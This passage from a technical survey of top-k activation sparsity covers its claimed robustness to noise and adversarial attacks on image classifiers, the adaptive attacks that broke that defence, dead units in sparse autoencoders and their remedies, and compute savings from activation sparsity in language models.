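Sparse activations appear to matter more than sparse weights. Under noise, networks with top-k and dense weights scored three to five points higher than the fully dense network. The effect of sparse weights depended on the activation function in the same layer. With top-k, they raised the average from 91.2% to 94.3%, but with ReLU they lowered it from 93.0% to 64.2%. Ahmad and Scheinkman do not explain this drop.

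The networks also differed in size. Those with top-k in the convolutional layers had 64 filters in the second layer, while the dense network had 30, and the extra filters may explain part of their advantage. The network in the second row of the table had the same filters as the dense one and fewer hidden units. Its gain was three points, and results for a given network typically varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. With ten runs of each network, this small gain is fairly likely to be real.

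In a second test, the networks had to recognise the spoken digits "zero" to "nine" through white noise. The dense and sparse networks had the same number of filters and hidden units, and without noise their accuracy was almost equal, at 96.4% and 96.7%. Over all noise levels, the sparse network gave 11,233 correct answers, 29% more than the dense network's 8,730. Dropout, which people often use to make networks more robust, reduced the dense network's score to 7,681. The sparse network combined top-k with sparse weights, so the test does not separate their effects.

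Both tests involve small networks and simple noise. They support the claim that top-k networks can be more robust to noise, but they do not show that the accidental-match argument explains why. Checking this would require measuring how many winners stay the same as the noise increases.

### Changes chosen by an attacker

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make the network misclassify it. For small images, attacks are usually limited to changing each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%, which is hard to see. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

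The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the network's error L changes with each pixel and moves every pixel in the direction that increases the error:

x_new = Proj(x + α sign(∇L))

where α is the step size and Proj brings any pixel that has moved too far back within the limit. The attack repeats this step, typically 20 to 100 times.

Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to such an attack. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If changing any one of them has the same small effect on the error, random changes to all of them mostly cancel out, and their combined effect is typically about √3,072, or 55, times that of changing one. An attacker who chooses the sign of every change can make the effects add up to 3,072 times that of changing one, which is about 55 times the effect of random changes.

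The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples that an attack generates against its current weights. This is slow because the attack has to run throughout training.

### What happens when two winners swap

Xiao and colleagues proposed a defence that needs much less computation. Attackers who rely on the gradient should struggle against a network whose gradient is useless to them. Top-k can make the gradient useless because its output, like that of an LWTA block, jumps when the winners change.

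Take the values (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5) again, with k = 2. If the third value rises past 2.5, the third unit replaces the last one. Suppose a unit in the next layer has a weight of 1 on the last unit and −1 on the third. Its input from these two units jumps from 2.5 to −2.5 at the swap. With ReLU, both units would stay active, and their combined contribution would pass smoothly through zero.

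In general, if unit j replaces unit i when both have the value v, the input to the next layer jumps by

(W_j − W_i) v

where W_i and W_j hold the outgoing weights of the two units. A small k makes v larger. With k = 4 in the same example, the last place would change hands at a value of about 1.0, and the same weights would give a jump of 2 instead of 5.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that swaps are closely spaced in a wide layer. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number changes no winners if there are no biases, so only changes at right angles to the input count. Let β be the squared size of such a change relative to the squared size of the input, m the number of inputs and γ the share of units that win. If the layer has at least about

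(m / γβ) log(m / γβ)

units, up to a constant factor, then with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−m) every change of that size or larger alters the set of winners. Doubling the width thus roughly halves β. The theorem applies to a single layer with random weights, before training, and it guarantees only that the set changes, not by how many units.

A smaller γ makes each jump larger but swaps rarer in a layer of a given width. In practice, robustness to PGD was best with γ around 0.1. Below that, accuracy fell sharply with and without an attack.

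The output also jumps when the weights change, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this need not prevent training. In a wide enough layer, they say, different training examples have almost separate sets of winners. A change in the weights then swaps winners for only a few examples at a time, and the jumps largely disappear in the sum over all the training data.

Both papers recommend the same activation function for nearly opposite reasons. Ahmad and Scheinkman expect a small change in the input to leave most winners in place and so have little effect on later layers. Xiao and colleagues expect it to replace a winner, with effects that spread through later layers and change the output abruptly. Replacing one winner among many fits both descriptions, and the effect depends on how the later layers process the change.

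The jumps also affect attempts to interpret a layer from its list of active units. When two units are nearly tied for the last of the k places, almost identical inputs can produce different lists, even though the two units' pre-activations hardly change.

### The reported gain in robustness

Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with top-k in several image classifiers. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.1. TRADES and free adversarial training are variants of adversarial training.

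| Training | Activation | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Top-k | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | Top-k | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | Top-k | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Free adversarial | ReLU | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| Free adversarial | Top-k | 78.4% | 49.1% |

Top-k improved robust accuracy in every case but lowered accuracy without an attack by three to five percentage points. The gain was even larger with adversarial training on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where robust accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.9%. Top-k also did better than local winner-take-all in these tests.

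Xiao and colleagues knew that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had defeated several defences that hid the gradient, often by substituting a smooth function for the part of the network that blocked it. They argued that top-k was different. They knew of no smooth function that would approximate it well, and an attacker would need one in every layer, so the errors would accumulate.

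They also tested transfer attacks, which create adversarial examples on one network and try them on another. If these work better than attacks that use the network's own gradient, the network is probably hiding its gradient. The transfer attacks worked less well.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends testing each defence with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, and counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Xiao and colleagues instead reported accuracy under the single most effective attack, which can overstate robustness. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is 50% by their measure and 0% by the stricter one.

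### How an adaptive attack broke the defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all. They chose top-k as one of the thirteen because its inventors had designed it to spoil gradients, an approach that earlier work considered a fundamental mistake.

They first questioned the assumption that gradient-based attacks are always the strongest. For instance, if a network rounded its class scores extremely finely, its gradient would be zero almost everywhere, but an attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing the scores at two nearby inputs. They also considered resistance to transfer attacks weak evidence of robustness. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights, so an adversarial example made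 for one often fails on the other.

They then ran PGD on the top-k network for 400 steps instead of 40. The error fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They plotted the class scores around an image and found that, along a random direction, the scores stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The attack behaved erratically because the gradient described the slope within one of these tiny plateaus and contained no information about the jumps between them.

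Suppose, for example, that in one dimension the error falls by 0.1 over every stretch of length 0.1 and then jumps up by 0.3. The gradient is −1 wherever it exists, so an attacker who uses it to increase the error would move left. But over a distance of 1 to the right, the error rises by 10 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2. An attacker who compares distant points would detect this rise and correctly move right.

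Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, of about the same size as the largest change allowed. They repeated this for each of 100 steps, which comes to two million perturbations per image. That is expensive, but it requires no new technique. The results were as follows:

| Top-k network (γ = 0.1) | Robust accuracy in the original tests | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
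|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Nearly every image therefore had an adversarial example within the permitted range, which the earlier attacks had missed. A network is robust only if its decision stays the same throughout that range. Top-k does not ensure this, because it hides the direction in which the decision changes without moving the point at which it changes. The jumps may even create more adversarial examples by switching a confident prediction to another class.

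Replacing ReLU with top-k seems to have destroyed the benefit of adversarial training. The adversarially trained top-k network had a robust accuracy of 0.16%, while the same network with ReLU had 43.6% in the original tests. The ReLU figure comes from weaker attacks, but adversarially trained ReLU networks have generally held up much better than 0.16% under strong attacks. Adversarial training depends on an attack that reliably finds the network's weaknesses. If top-k prevents the attack from finding them, the network isn't trained against them and remains vulnerable to a stronger attack.

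The new evaluation covered one network design, one dataset and the value of γ for which the original paper reported its strongest results. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a smooth approximation of top-k could break the defence with less computation. A more efficient attack would not change the conclusion, and the reason the defence failed applies to any network that relies on jumps for protection.

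### Later evaluations and random winners

Researchers have since developed better ways to detect weak attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third also uses gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack and a version that needs slightly more computation gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

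Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test of the attack itself. It works in four steps for each image:

1. Generate slightly changed copies of the image, some well within the permitted range and some at its edge.
2. Keep all layers of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
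3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. Every copy at the edge is now an adversarial example, because the new network assigns it to a different class from the original image.
4. Run the attack on this modified network.

An attack that misses these planted examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues examined 13 defences and found that the original evaluations of 11 failed this test. They list discontinuous activation functions among the mechanisms that hinder attacks, and conclude that only adversarial training and its variants had held up by 2022.

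Some researchers have combined adversarial training with another form of competition. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, used the random blocks described earlier, in which the unit with the largest pre-activation is only the most likely winner. They adversarially trained WideResNet-34 networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 and compared them with published results for the same networks with ReLU:

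| Relative width | ReLU, no attack | Random blocks, no attack | ReLU, PGD | Random blocks, PGD | Random blocks, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 87.0% | 49.2% | 81.9% | 74.7% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 91.9% | 54.4% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 92.3% | 55.8% | 84.3% | 82.6% |

The best competing method in their comparison reached 65.9% under AutoAttack, using additional training images. Such a large gain from changing only the activation function would be remarkable, especially because accuracy without an attack also rose. Adversarial defences usually lower that accuracy while improving robustness, as top-k did in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

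These figures are hard to interpret because the winners are chosen at random, so the attacker gets a different gradient at every step. Panousis and colleagues addressed this by averaging 20 gradients at each point for the two PGD attacks in AutoAttack. Accuracy under the more effective of the two was still between 76.2% and 79.0%. However, averaging over random winners at a single point does not show how the error changes further away, which was the information used to break the top-k defence. Tramèr and colleagues warn that averaging is not enough against a randomised defence if the attack optimises an unsuitable objective. Square Attack does not use gradients, but it relies on noisy outputs to determine whether a change has helped.

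An attacker may also be able to exploit the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues broke another randomised defence by submitting the same image repeatedly, because the network misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Panousis and colleagues used a single random draw per prediction, so the same approach might work on some images. Averaging many draws would make the predictions steadier but would remove some of the obstruction that they credit for the robustness.

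The evidence for random blocks therefore consists of the inventors' tests, which include a strong standard attack but none designed for this network. An evaluator could plant adversarial examples in the network, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with other defences, and check whether AutoAttack finds them. Adversarial training with ReLU already achieves about 56% under PGD at the largest width, so such a test would have to confirm the 28 points above that.

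## Why do units die under top-k, and how is training kept stable?

When some units of a layer die, the rest have to represent all the features, so they are more likely to be polysemantic. The dead units also waste computation, because the layer still calculates their pre-activations. Early competitive networks also had dead units, and backpropagation does not eliminate them.

### How a small lead grows

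We can write the output of unit j as y_j = m_j z_j, where m_j is 1 if the unit wins and 0 if it loses. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the pre-activation z_j is then

∂L/∂z_j = m_j ∂L/∂y_j

Winners receive the same gradient as they would without competition, and losers receive zero. The m_j also depend on the pre-activations, but a small change in these usually doesn't change which units win, so backpropagation treats the m_j as constants. The gradient therefore contains no information about whether a different set of winners would have done better.

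In this example, a layer has three input lines and two units, one of which wins for each input. Input A switches on lines 1 and 2, and input B switches on lines 2 and 3. Both outgoing weights are fixed at 1, and the correct output is 2 for both inputs. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.2, so a winner with output o adds 0.2 × (2 − o) to its weight on each active line. Unit 2's weights stay at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

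| | Weights of unit 1 | Unit 1 on A | Unit 2 on A | Unit 1 on B | Unit 2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| After step 1 (input A) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After step 2 (input B) | (0.8, 0.82, 0.52) | 1.62 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.8 |

At first, unit 1 wins on A and unit 2 wins on B. Step 1 trains unit 1 on A, but line 2 is active in both A and B, so unit 1 also overtakes unit 2 on B. In step 2, unit 1 wins on B and extends its lead from 0.1 to 0.54. If training continues, unit 1 learns the correct output for both inputs and unit 2 never wins again.

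The winner's lead grows because more activity lowers the error. If the correct output were 0, the winner's value would fall until the other unit overtook it. A dead unit can also recover if training changes an earlier layer, because that changes the unit's inputs. An SAE's inputs come from a finished model, so its dead units cannot recover this way.

### Bad starts and stale momentum

As in competitive learning, some units are dead from the beginning because their random starting weights are too far from the data. Makhzani and Frey write that when k is small, the network assigns single units to groups of training examples in the first few passes through the data, much as k-means does. Later passes reinforce these units and leave the others unchanged.

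The optimiser can also kill units. Many optimisers use momentum and update each weight using a running average of past gradients. With the common setting of 0.9, a gradient has only a tenth of its total effect in its own step. The rest follows in later steps, even if the unit no longer wins. Bricken and colleagues call this stale momentum and found that it killed a large fraction of the units in their SDMLP network.

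Adam causes a second problem because it also divides each step by a running average of the gradient's size. After a unit has been inactive for a long time, both this average and the momentum average are close to zero. With Adam's usual settings, the first new gradient then produces a step about three times as large as a steady gradient would. Bricken and colleagues avoided both problems by using plain gradient descent without momentum, which usually trains more slowly.

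Momentum should matter less if units win in nearly every batch. Korznikov and colleagues trained their main model with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on 16,384 tokens per step. Eight of the 8,192 units win for each token, so a unit wins 16 times per step on average.

### A different effect with a similar name

The term "gradient starvation" would suit losing units, but *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it for a different effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains that once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, the example produces little gradient for learning any other. In its demonstration, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift of the points made one coordinate enough to separate the classes, the network ignored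 the other coordinate.

In this effect, every unit's gradient fades because the error is small, whereas under top-k a loser's gradient is zero however large the error is. Both effects can occur together, as in the example above. Unit 2 first loses its gradient because unit 1 wins. Once unit 1 has learned both inputs, letting gradients reach unit 2 would not help, because there is no error left to correct.

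To add to the confusion, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar term for dead units.

### How many units die

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports dead units in SAEs trained on the outputs of two models, BGE and Gemini, that turn medical texts into vectors. The table shows the results without a special loss for reviving them, ordered by how often an average unit wins:

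| Model | SAE units | k | Average unit wins on | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,216 | 64 | 0.7% of texts | 29.4% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 128 | 1.4% | 14.1% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 64 | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 256 | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 256 | 8.3% | 1.0% |

The share of dead units falls steadily as the average unit wins more often, even across the two models. The problem can be much worse in very wide layers. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with about two million units and k = 32 on GPT-2, so the average unit would win on only 0.0015% of tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the units died.

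These figures depend on how a dead unit is defined. Gao and colleagues count a unit as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses windows of 10,000 training steps, which cover 10 to 50 million tokens, because units for rare features often look dead over shorter periods. It also measures the recovery rate, the share of units dead in one window that are active in the next, because the number of dead units can stay constant while some recover and others die.

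### Remedies that work with any loss

One approach is to start with many winners. Makhzani and Frey trained their k-sparse autoencoder on MNIST digits by lowering k steadily from 100 to 15 over the first half of training and then keeping it there. This gave every unit a good chance to learn something before competition became strict. The drawbacks are that the network spends half its training at sparsity levels it will not use, and that the schedule also has to be tuned.

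The method also works in hidden layers trained on a task. SDMLP forgot much more without it. Xiao and colleagues found that their image classifiers converged slowly if 20% or fewer of the units won, so they started with a larger share of winners and reduced it in small steps, training for two passes through the data after each. This took little more time than training at the final sparsity from the start.

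A gentler version reduces the output of losing units gradually. A losing unit outputs α f(z_j), where f is the ordinary activation function and α falls from 1 to 0. At α = 0.5, losing units still pass on half their value and receive half their usual gradient. Takahashi and colleagues lower α over the first fifth of training and say that this greatly improves convergence, but they give no comparison with a model trained without it.

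Both methods stop helping once the layer is fully sparse. *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes* (2026) describes a network that repeatedly returns to dense training. One version makes the layers sparser until the smoothed training accuracy falls more than 0.2 below its best value, then makes all units active again and restarts the cycle. The aim is a network that works at several levels of sparsity, but each restart also gives inactive units another chance to learn.

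Makhzani and Frey's winner-take-all autoencoders prevent dead units more directly by giving each unit a quota of wins per batch. With a quota of 5%, every unit wins on five examples in a batch of 100, so it receives gradients from each batch. All units trained successfully even with a quota of 1%. A linear classifier using the learned features had a 1.20% error rate on MNIST, compared with 1.35% for features from a k-sparse autoencoder.

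The quota forces units to be active even when no input matches them. A feature that occurs in one example out of 1,000 is missing from about 90% of batches of 100, but its unit still has to win five times in each batch. This could make the unit polysemantic. The quota also requires a batch, so Makhzani and Frey removed it after training and used all the positive values. In a network trained on a task, later layers would then receive much denser input than during training, unless a fixed threshold replaced the quota. Ahmad and Scheinkman's boosting method is a less strict alternative that makes rarely active units more likely to win.

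BatchTopK selects the largest values across a whole batch and does not guarantee that any particular unit will be selected. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested it on artificial data and found that dead units became more common when only 15 units were active on average, despite an extra loss for reviving them. Many of the units counted as dead were still active on rare occasions.

Resampling restarts dead units with new weights. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues randomly reinitialise all units that are active on fewer than one in 200,000 tokens. This method can be used with any loss, but it also erases units that represent real features if those features are rare enough. The new random weights may also fail for the same reason as the original ones. Even with resampling, 3.5% of the units in their main model were dead, as were 22.9% in a model twice as wide.

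### Gradients for the losers

Another group of methods keeps hard selection but replaces the gradient with a surrogate. The simplest surrogate is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the selection during backpropagation:

∂L/∂z_j = ∂L/∂y_j for winners and losers alike

In the two-unit example, step 1 would now also add 0.2 to unit 2's weights on lines 1 and 2. Unit 2's value on B would rise to 1.0, compared with 0.9 for unit 1, so unit 2 would still win on B.

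Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used this estimator in *Q-Sparse* to train language models with 300 million to 7 billion weights. They applied top-k by absolute value to the input of every linear map, including those in the attention layers. In a model with 300 million weights and half the values kept, the ordinary gradient became much smaller towards the first layers, while the straight-through gradient stayed close to that of a dense model. The ordinary gradient can shrink this way because top-k removes some of its components at each layer. If all components are about equally large, removing half reduces the gradient's length to 71%, and doing so ten times in succession reduces it to 3%. In a transformer the gradient shrinks less, because part of it bypasses the layers through the residual stream.

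Wang and colleagues thus show that the estimator preserves the size of the gradient, but not that fewer units die. The estimator is also inaccurate because it adjusts each loser as if its output had been used, so many losers may move to correct the same error although none of them affects the network's output. The losers' outgoing weights still do not change, since the gradient for those weights is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero. If losers learn from every input, competition also no longer protects their incoming weights from being overwritten by new tasks.

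A surrogate based on softmax can indicate whether another winner would have been better. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling*, select a single winner but use the derivative of softmax for the gradient. If p_j is the softmax probability of unit j, and g_j is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output, then

∂L/∂z_j = p_j (g_j − Σ p_i g_i)

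A loser's pre-activation therefore rises if its output would lower the loss by more than the weighted average over all units. But p_j is tiny for a unit far behind. If two units' pre-activations differ by 10, the loser's p_j is about 0.00005, so this surrogate helps close competitors much more than dead units. Zhou and colleagues use it in attention layers, where tokens compete, and it is unclear how well it would work in a wide MLP layer.

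### Remedies that need a reconstruction target

SAEs have an advantage over ordinary hidden layers because their correct output is known exactly. The difference between the input x and the reconstruction x̂ is what the active units have missed, and dead units can be trained to reconstruct it.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this difference to resample dead units, following a recipe from *Towards Monosemanticity*. A dead unit receives an output direction that points along the reconstruction error of a training example, rather than random weights, and its incoming weights are set to match. Resampling switches off if more than 80% of the units are dead.

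Gao and colleagues use an auxiliary loss instead, which trains dead units continuously. It has three steps:

1. Compute the error of the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
2. Select the dead units with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and compute their combined output ê.
3. Add α‖e − ê‖² to the training loss, typically with α = 1/32.

Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the active units reconstruct it as (3, 0), leaving an error e = (0, 1). A dead unit has the output direction (0, 1) and a pre-activation of 0.2. The auxiliary loss before scaling is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and lowering it raises the pre-activation towards 1. The pre-activation may eventually be large enough for the main top-k step to select the unit. If the active units already reconstructed the input perfectly, the auxiliary loss would not push the dead unit to become active.

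The extra loss increases computation by only about 10%. Gao and colleagues also initialised each unit's incoming weights to point in the same direction as its outgoing weights. On its own, a unit that starts this way always reduces the reconstruction error when it becomes active, whereas one with unrelated incoming and outgoing weights may increase it. The researchers attribute most of the reduction in dead units to these two measures together. In their largest SAE, with 16 million units, only 7% were dead.

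In *Explanations that Transfer*, the auxiliary loss reduced dead units in the Gemini SAE from 2,713 to 38 with k = 64, and from 1,296 to 184 with k = 128, but the results varied widely between the three runs of each setting. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that dead units took much longer to revive in SAEs with a smaller k, and in some of these SAEs they never all revived. This may be why making the sparsest SAEs wider did not improve their reconstructions. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss earlier, to units that are rarely active but not yet dead.

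A transcoder can also use the auxiliary loss, because it is trained to match the original MLP layer's output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the loss to transcoders whose units compete across all layers of a model. It repeats the same competition among only the dead units.

A hidden layer trained to predict the next token has no such target. Backpropagation gives the direction in which its output should change, but not the output it should have produced. One could train dead units to follow that direction, but it would be unclear how far. For now, schedules, random resampling and surrogate gradients are the more natural choices for top-k layers inside a language model.

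### Sudden failures

Gao and colleagues found that, at higher learning rates, training their large SAEs on GPT-4 activations diverged unless they capped the size of the gradient. The auxiliary loss very occasionally produced invalid numbers, so they set it to zero in those steps to keep the run from collapsing. The largest learning rate that still converged was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units, so an SAE with 16 times as many units could use a learning rate at most a quarter as large.

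These failures have no obvious connection to winners swapping places. Xiao and colleagues also concluded that the jumps in top-k's output do not harm training. *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) found that the k-th largest value changes so little during training that a network can keep the same threshold for 100 steps. With a target of 90% zeros, the actual share of zeros stayed close to the target and fluctuated less as training went on. But the units above the threshold can still change while the threshold stays stable.

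Makhzani and Frey give a condition under which the right winners are certain to be selected. Suppose an input is a sum of k unit-length directions with positive strengths, from z_1, the largest, down to z_k. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of the layer's directions. The k largest pre-activations then identify the correct units if

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z_1)

Despite overlap with other directions, a correct unit's pre-activation is at least z_k − kμz_1, and an incorrect unit's is at most kμz_1. With eight equally strong directions, these bounds guarantee correct selection only if no cosine exceeds 1/16, or about 0.06. This is very strict for a layer with thousands of units and only 256 inputs, since a typical pair of random directions in 256 dimensions has a cosine of about that size. Selection can still be correct when the condition fails, but superposition makes mistakes more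 likely.

### Choosing k

A network also adapts to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k slightly in a trained SAE, the reconstruction improved, but raising k further made it substantially worse because the additional units had never learned to contribute together. They solved this by adding a second loss, computed with four times as many winners and given an eighth of the weight, though this made results at the original k slightly worse.

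Too large a k can make many units active on a large share of tokens, and these units are noticeably harder to interpret. This happened at k = 512 in SAEs trained on GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. In the k-sparse autoencoder, units learned small local patterns at k = 100 and longer strokes at k = 40, but k = 10 was too small and the features became too global.

In language models, increasing k soon brings smaller gains. Takahashi and colleagues trained small models and measured perplexities of 18.75 at k = 8, 16.13 at k = 64 and 15.81 at k = 512, compared with 14.67 for a dense model. Increasing k from 8 to 64 lowered perplexity about eight times as much as increasing it from 64 to 512.

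## How much computation does top-k sparsity save in language models?

A losing unit outputs zero, so a program can skip its outgoing weights. If only 10% of an ordinary layer's units win, the program can skip 90% of the outgoing weights, but this saves only about 45% of the layer's computation because the program first has to find the winners.

### Why reading weights takes most of the time

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the processor fetches nearly all the model's weights from memory and uses each for only one multiplication and one addition, so the fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, therefore call generation memory-bound when the model handles only one or a few texts at a time. In training, or when the model reads a prompt, the processor can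 use each weight for many tokens at once, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion weights, or 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Liu and colleagues measured about 50 tokens per second on an A6000 graphics processor (GPU), so about 700 gigabytes of weights passed from memory to the processor every second. If the processor could skip half the weights, it could generate text almost twice as fast.

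Skipping weights works best if all the weights of one unit are next to each other in memory, because GPUs fetch several neighbouring numbers at a time. Scattered zeros in a weight matrix are much harder to exploit.

### An MLP layer with 10% of its units active

An MLP layer with 4,096 inputs from the residual stream and 16,384 units has two matrices, W_in and W_out, with 67.1 million weights each. Finding the winners requires all the pre-activations, so the processor must read all of W_in. If 10% of the units win, it needs only 6.7 million weights from W_out. It therefore reads 73.8 million weights instead of 134.2 million, a saving of 45%. If a share p of the units wins, the saving is (1 − p)/2, which is less than half even with a single winner.

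A larger saving requires predicting the winners. Deja Vu, a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues, trains a small extra network to do this. Missing an active unit changes the layer's output, while selecting an inactive one only causes an unnecessary read, so it makes sense to select too many. In one of their examples, the predictor selects 20% of the units although only 5% are active. The processor then reads 20% of both matrices plus the predictor's weights. Liu and colleagues report that Deja Vu doubled the speed of OPT-175B, an older model with 175 billion weights.

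You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, built the predictor into the layer itself. They split the input vector x into two parts, x_1 and x_2, and compute

output = W_out (GELU(TopK(W_1 x_1)) ⊙ W_2 x_2)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The first part of the input determines which units win, and the processor reads W_2 and W_out only for those units. The layer cannot mispredict its winners, because the prediction defines them. For the layer in our example, with the input split in half, the number of weights read (in millions) is as follows:

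| Layer | First matrix | Second matrix | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 67.1 | 67.1 | 100% |
| Top 10% | 67.1 | 6.7 | 55% |
| Top 10%, selected using half the input | 36.9 | 6.7 | 33% |
| Top 10%, with a perfect and free predictor | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10% |

These figures cover only the MLP layer. Attention layers have weights too, so the saving for a whole model is smaller unless they also become sparse.

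### Why older models are sparse and newer ones are not

In transformers with ReLU, most MLP units output zero for any given token, even though nothing in training explicitly requires it. Liu and colleagues put the share of zeros at around 95%. Deja Vu relies on this sparsity, which You and colleagues call the lazy neuron phenomenon, and does not need a top-k rule.

Most newer language models use smoother activation functions because they perform better. Many have gated MLP layers, such as SwiGLU, which have three matrices instead of two:

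output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is zero only at z = 0. At z = −1 it is −0.27, and at z = −4 it is still −0.07. GELU behaves similarly. Many units therefore have values close to zero, but the processor can skip a unit without changing the output only if its value is exactly zero.

Replacing SiLU with ReLU in a finished model does not solve the problem. ReLU removes a value of −0.27 but keeps one of 0.03, although the first probably matters more. When Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried this with Mistral-7B in *CATS*, its average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 69.9% to 32.3%. Further training can recover much of the lost accuracy, but Liu and colleagues say this may take up to hundreds of billions of tokens.

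### Removing small values from a finished model

Lee and colleagues instead zeroed the gate values with the smallest magnitudes. For each MLP layer, they recorded the values of SiLU(W_gate x) on 500 text samples, chose a threshold that a target share of the absolute values (such as 50%) fell below, and then kept it fixed. Mistral-7B's average accuracy was 68.9% with 50% zeros, 67.1% with 70%, and 43.7% with 90%.

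The processor still has to read all of W_gate to compute the gate values. In Llama-2-7B, the other two MLP matrices contain about 45% of the weights in each transformer block, so when half the gate values are zero, the processor avoids only about 22% of the reads. This would make generation at most 1.29 times as fast, and Lee and colleagues measured 1.18 times.

TEAL, a method by Liu and colleagues, sets small values to zero in the input of every matrix in the attention and MLP layers. To decide how sparse each input should be, it starts without any zeros and repeatedly increases the sparsity of whichever input adds the least error to the block's output. For Llama-3-8B, this search took less than an hour on one GPU.

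Spreading the zeros more widely keeps perplexity much lower. To skip 40% of the weights in Llama-2-7B, CATS has to set about 90% of the gate values to zero, which raises perplexity from 5.07 to 43.8. TEAL raises it only to 5.22 at the same 40%. Larger models also lost less accuracy from sparsity. At 65% zeros, Llama-2-70B lost about three points of average accuracy on six tasks, while Llama-3-8B lost more than 15.

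Both methods use fixed thresholds, so their units do not compete, and the number of active units varies from token to token. Most of TEAL's zeros are outside the MLP units, because only one of the seven matrices in each block takes those units' outputs as input.

*TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) combines thresholds with top-k. The method lets the number of active values vary between tokens within limits, and makes blocks less sparse where sparsity does more harm. On Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, it had better perplexity and accuracy than TEAL and WINA, which uses a fixed top-k. The advantage was largest at high sparsity. *ActTail* (2026) also criticises methods that apply the same sparsity everywhere.

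### Training the model to be sparse

A model that is sparse during training can adapt to it. Wang and colleagues found that their Q-Sparse models, which use top-k before every linear map, matched dense models of the same size trained on the same data at about 40% zeros. To predict the loss at other levels, they fitted the formula

L = E + (B + C e^(β/(1 − S))) / N^α

where N is the number of weights and S the share of zeros. E is the loss that remains even in an infinitely large model, and the fit gave B = 0.01, C = 1.89, β = 0.05 and α = 0.10. With these values, the part of the loss above E is about 3% larger at 40% zeros than in a dense model of the same size, 12% larger at 70% and 57% larger at 90%.

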